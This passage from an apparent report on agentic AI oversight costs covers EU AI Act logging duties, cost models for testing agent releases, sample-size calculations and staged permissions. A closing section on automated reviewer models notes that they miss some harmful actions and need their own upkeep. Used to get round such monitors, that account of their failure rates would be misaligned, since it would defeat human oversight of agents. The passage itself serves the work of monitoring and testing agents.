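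Those duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that other parts of the Act kept their original dates.

| Duties | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| On providers of general-purpose models | Already in force |
| Transparency, with a limited exception | 2 August 2026 |
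| On high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| On high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The provider of a high-risk system will have to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, keep it up to date, and retain it for ten years. The documentation must describe the system's components and software versions, include dated and signed test reports, and record relevant changes over the system's life. Smaller companies have lighter duties, which the July amendments extended to mid-sized ones, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

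High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In the invented case, the six months from 18 March ended on 18 September, so an employer that kept the log only for the minimum period could have deleted it before the applicant complained.

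The Act specifies log contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. For the rest, it requires logs that help with purposes such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but it doesn't expressly require full prompts, tool results or memory snapshots. A log of decisions and times might therefore satisfy the law but contain far too little for an auditor to reproduce any decision. Keeping less can also be justified, because full traces of job applications contain a lot of personal data.

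The law requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties, so an employer that rewrites a purchased agent's instructions could legally become its provider. For systems that keep learning, providers can describe some changes in advance, and those changes don't count as substantial modifications.

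The legal test sensibly depends on a change's effects rather than its size, but a provider may need to run experiments to find out whether a new sentence in a prompt was a substantial modification. The definition also refers to "a change", so it is unclear whether it covers 200 small edits that affect compliance only in combination. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

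Records matter even more for older systems because of an exemption. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The date of such a change is easy to establish for a medical device with fixed software, but a recruitment agent might go through a thousand harness releases between late 2027 and late 2029. To still claim the exemption then, its provider would have to show that none of those releases had significantly changed the design, which it could do only if it had kept a full copy of the system from before 2 December 2027.

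## How does the cost of oversight grow?

Retests, full traces and preserved old versions all cost money, and much of that cost comes back with every change. Such recurring costs make up the "stochastic tax" that Hydari and colleagues distinguish from technical debt. They spread it over the transactions the agent completes in a period, such as the invoices it processes in a month:

tax per transaction = (evaluation + monitoring + retries + escalation + revalidation + delay + tokens + security) ÷ completed transactions

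Evaluation here means building and running the routine tests, revalidation means retesting after a change of model, prompt, tool or policy, and escalation means having people handle doubtful cases. A team can reduce technical debt by removing contradictory instructions or documenting its tools, but some oversight work always remains because even a well-maintained agent needs tests and monitoring.

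### What debt adds to the bill

Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, separate the cost that any agent would incur from the part that debt adds. They score a system's debt, D, from 0 to 1 and calculate each of the eight costs as:

cost = (fixed cost + cost per transaction × transactions) × (1 + β × D) × exposure

The number β sets how strongly debt raises that particular cost. Exposure rises with the number of users and tools, the length of the tasks, the agent's autonomy and the variability of its model. Setting D to zero gives the cost of a debt-free agent in the same conditions, and the rest of the bill is due to debt. For an agent that pays invoices, the model gives these results:

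| Transactions a month | Debt score | Tax per transaction | Without debt | Added by debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | $1.81 | $1.65 | $0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | $2.63 | $1.65 | $0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | $0.75 | $0.69 | $0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | $1.08 | $0.69 | $0.39 |

All these numbers come from a simulation of a hypothetical agent. The researchers chose every price and every β, and they call these values illustrative. In the busier setting, the tax nearly doubles between no debt and the maximum, but only because they set β between 0.3 and 2.5. A company could replace these guesses with its own estimates by comparing its costs before and after a clean-up, as long as its use of the agent stayed about the same.

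The model probably also overstates the cost of oversight, because it includes the agent's entire token bill, much of which pays for doing the work. That bill makes up about a third of the tax at 10,000 transactions when there is no debt. In another simulation, a team that lets debt build up for a year ends up paying about $45,600 a year more than a team that cleans it up, but the comparison leaves out the cost of the cleanup.

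The effect of scale is easier to believe, because a set of tests costs about the same to maintain whether the agent handles 1,000 invoices or 10,000. Oversight therefore costs more per transaction in a small system.

### The price of testing one release

The Qwen Code experiment provides measured figures for one part of oversight, the testing of each release. It ran each release 100 times, and the latest releases used about 668,000 tokens per run. Testing a release this way takes about 67 million tokens, or about 668 million a week if there are ten releases a week.

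Converting tokens into dollars is error-prone. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found a benchmark run whose published cost was $489.29 but should have been $41.76, because the two figures accounted for cached text differently. Measured costs per task are a better guide. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, cite $715 to $935 for one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with three leading models, or $1.43 to $1.87 a task. At those prices, 100 runs cost less than $200, so testing ten releases a week with 100 runs each costs under $2,000, which a company that employs a team of engineers can afford.

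But 100 runs can detect only very large losses. Suppose an update lowers the resolve rate from 30.5%, the average in the experiment, to 25.5%, so that the agent fails about one in six of the tasks it used to solve. If the team tests each version on its own random sample of tasks, the number of runs it needs per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.305 × 0.695 + 0.255 × 0.745) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,260

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Testing each version then takes about 840 million tokens, and testing ten releases a week would cost roughly $1 million a year at the prices above. With 100 runs per version, the resolve rate would have to fall by about 16 points, to less than half its old level, before the team had an 80% chance of noticing.

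### Reusing the same tasks

The team can get by with far fewer runs if it gives both versions the same tasks. Some tasks are much harder than others, and using the same ones removes the chance that one version simply drew an easier set. What matters then is how often the two versions get different results on the same task. Two runs of a single Qwen Code release disagreed 12.3% of the time. If an old and a new release disagree about that often:

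n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.123 − 0.05²) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 380

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that testing both models on the same questions roughly halves the variance, which would put the figure nearer 660. Two neighbouring releases of one harness should behave more alike than two different models, so the true figure is probably closer to 380.

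A team could also run a small set of tasks many times. Whether that works depends on what the update broke, as a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows:

number of tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K) ÷ (size of the loss)²

K is the number of times each version attempts each task. The two σ² terms measure the random run-to-run variation of the old and new versions, and ω² measures how unevenly the update affects different tasks. Repetition shrinks the σ² terms but not ω².

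If the update makes every task slightly less likely to succeed, ω² is close to zero, and about 50 tasks with eight runs each are enough. But if the update completely breaks 5% of tasks and doesn't affect the others, the team needs about 150 tasks, however many times it runs each one. About 8% of 50-task sets would contain no broken tasks. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) gives a similar figure, 157 tasks, for a 5-point change that affects tasks in only one direction. With 60 tasks, its test can't detect any change smaller than 10 points.

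Small losses cost much more to detect than large ones, because halving the size of the loss quadruples the number of runs needed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents through all of SWE-bench Verified ten times each. With the typical variation they measured, a team needs two full passes per version to detect a 5-point change, nine for a 2-point change and 36 for a 1-point change. Thirty-six passes would cost $26,000 to $34,000 at the prices that Shi and colleagues cite, and few teams will pay that for each release.

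### Parts, pairs or changes?

As developers add parts to an agent, the cost of overseeing it could grow in at least three ways. The table shows each one for a system that goes from 40 parts to 80.

| Cost grows with | Effect of doubling the parts |
| --- | --- |
| The number of parts | Cost doubles |
| The number of pairs of parts | 780 pairs become 3,160, so cost quadruples |
| Changes × parts | Cost doubles if the pace of change stays the same, and quadruples if it doubles too |

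Oversight takes more work as a system gains parts, because each tool or rule needs its own tests and its own entry in the inventory. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) reports on a codebase that agents extended over 122 rounds. The number of unit tests, which check small pieces of code, grew by 70%, from about 6,400 to 10,913. The time for a full test run grew by nearly the same proportion, from about 90 minutes to 150. This is one project, and its figures come mainly from ordinary software tests, which don't need hundreds of repetitions.

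In principle, a team has to consider every pair of instructions, but Mason's filters ruled out most pairs in Claude Code's prompt. The model by Hydari and colleagues includes terms for pairs of debts that make each other worse, but these terms are assumptions, and a team can set them to zero. Boundaries between parts also reduce the number of pairs to consider. If developers divide 80 parts into eight separate groups of ten, only 360 pairs remain within the groups.

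Teams rarely test pairs of components one at a time, because running the whole agent tests many pairs at once. Interactions add work mostly after something goes wrong, when engineers have to find the combination responsible. OpenAI's developers removed dozens of feature flags during such a search.

The best evidence is for oversight work that grows as **changes × parts**, although it comes from ordinary software. If a team reruns every test after every change, the number of test runs is the number of changes multiplied by the number of tests. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Nickell and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google could not test each code change individually, despite "enormous resources". *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem at Facebook.

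Both companies responded by testing less per change. Facebook trained a program on past results to choose which tests to run. Google skips some tests and checks many versions in one batch, because the growth in demand was "untenable even for a large company", according to *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*. A company's spending on testing can therefore stay flat while the share of changes it tests properly falls.

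### Cheaper tests

Agent developers can also choose their tests more carefully. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared 14 ways of picking a subset of benchmark tasks without running the agent first. In one example, using 100 well-spread tasks instead of all 500 cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a success rate within 0.8 points of the full result. A different method was better at finding failures. When a language model picked the tasks it judged hardest, 53% of them exposed a failure, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks. Those harder tasks are unsuitable for estimating how often an agent succeeds, because they would make it look much worse than it is.

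Shi and colleagues reduce the cost of individual runs with a program that monitors the agent and stops the run once success or failure looks nearly certain. This eliminates 13% to 26% of the steps, but it also shifts an agent's measured resolve rate by one or two points on average. A shift of that size is acceptable when looking for a 10-point loss but too large when looking for a 1-point loss.

Testers can also stop as soon as the evidence is clear, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. Bhardwaj (2026) reports in *AgentAssay* that this reduced the number of runs by 78%. The paper also estimates that a conventional regression check of 50 scenarios, with 100 runs each, costs $25,000 to $75,000. That estimate assumes $5 to $15 per run, but Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each. The cost depends so much on the length of the task and the choice of model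 that a general estimate is of little use.

### Contracts, permissions and slower releases

Some controls reduce how much a team has to test statistically. One is a typed tool contract, a rule in ordinary code about what a tool accepts. A payment tool might require a numeric amount and the identifier of a registered supplier, and reject anything else. Programmers can test this rule with a few exact checks that stay valid when the model changes. The contract won't stop a correctly formatted payment to the wrong supplier, so the team still has to test the agent's judgement.

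Hydari and colleagues also recommend staged permissions, with actions sorted by the harm they could do:

- **Green:** the agent acts alone, for example when it sorts support tickets.
- **Yellow:** it acts within set limits, such as scheduling payments below a certain amount to known suppliers.
- **Red:** a person must approve the action, such as writing to a live database.

A team can accept weaker test results for a green action because people can easily undo it. But approvals take staff time, and the time needed grows with use. If 5% of 10,000 monthly invoices need a six-minute check, the checks take 50 hours a month.

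A fixed test set of important cases lets a team compare versions on the same tasks, which cuts the number of runs needed by half or more. But the set goes out of date as the work changes. When the team replaces some of the tasks, it has to run the old version on the new ones before it can compare versions again.

Releasing less often is the simplest way to reduce retesting. Going from ten releases a week to 2.5 cuts retesting by three-quarters and also reduces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about 13 of 520 harmless releases a year would show an apparent loss by chance, compared with about three of 130.

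Batching releases makes problems harder to trace because each release contains more changes that could have caused them. A Qwen Code release had about 14 commits on average, so four releases combined would have about 55. Engineers can find a single faulty commit by repeatedly halving the range, which takes up to four rounds with 14 commits and six with 55. At 380 runs a round, the two extra rounds add 760 runs, but testing one release instead of four avoids 1,140. Batching therefore still requires fewer runs, unless the fault comes from several changes acting together. Users also wait longer for improvements, though a team can release urgent security fixes separately.

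### Reviewers that need reviewing

An automated reviewer, usually a second model that checks the agent's actions, can greatly reduce how much people have to read. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, it flags 90 of those and 495 harmless ones. People then read 585 actions instead of 10,000, but about 85% of the flagged actions are harmless and ten harmful ones get through.

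The reviewer is also software, with its own prompt, model and retirement date. To know that it still catches 90%, the team needs a set of harmful and harmless examples and must rerun the reviewer on them whenever the reviewer changes. Changes to the agent can also require retesting, because a new tool produces kinds of action that the reviewer has never judged. Every monitor therefore adds parts that somebody has to maintain. Hydari and colleagues list two common mistakes in accounting for these costs: treating safeguards as a one-time expense and forgetting the upkeep of the test set.

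### Workload and spending

The consultancy BCG's figures for what companies will have to manage come from a scenario for 2028, not from measured spending. In the scenario, a typical large company has up to 1,300 subprocesses with five to seven agents each, which leads to over 100,000 new "technology assets". Only 6,500 to 9,100 of these would be agents, so most must be tools, data stores and other components, although BCG later refers to 100,000 agents. BCG also estimates that only about 15% of companies have the systems to manage these assets. It advises companies on building such systems, so it benefits if the figures alarm them.

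Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured the work that reaches maintainers of open-source harnesses. Gemini CLI received about 44 new issues a day and merged about 22 pull requests a day. GitHub CLI, an older command-line tool, received three issues a day. About 30% of the commits to the harnesses were bug fixes. These figures don't show how many hours people spent on this work, and agents may have done some of the reviewing.

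The cost is also spread unevenly. BCG estimates that a fully agentic workflow uses around a million tokens a day. If the workflow's test runs were as long as Qwen Code's, a single 380-run test would use as many tokens as the workflow does in about eight months. The maker of a popular harness can spread that expense over all its users, but a company that changes its own instruction file must pay for the whole test.
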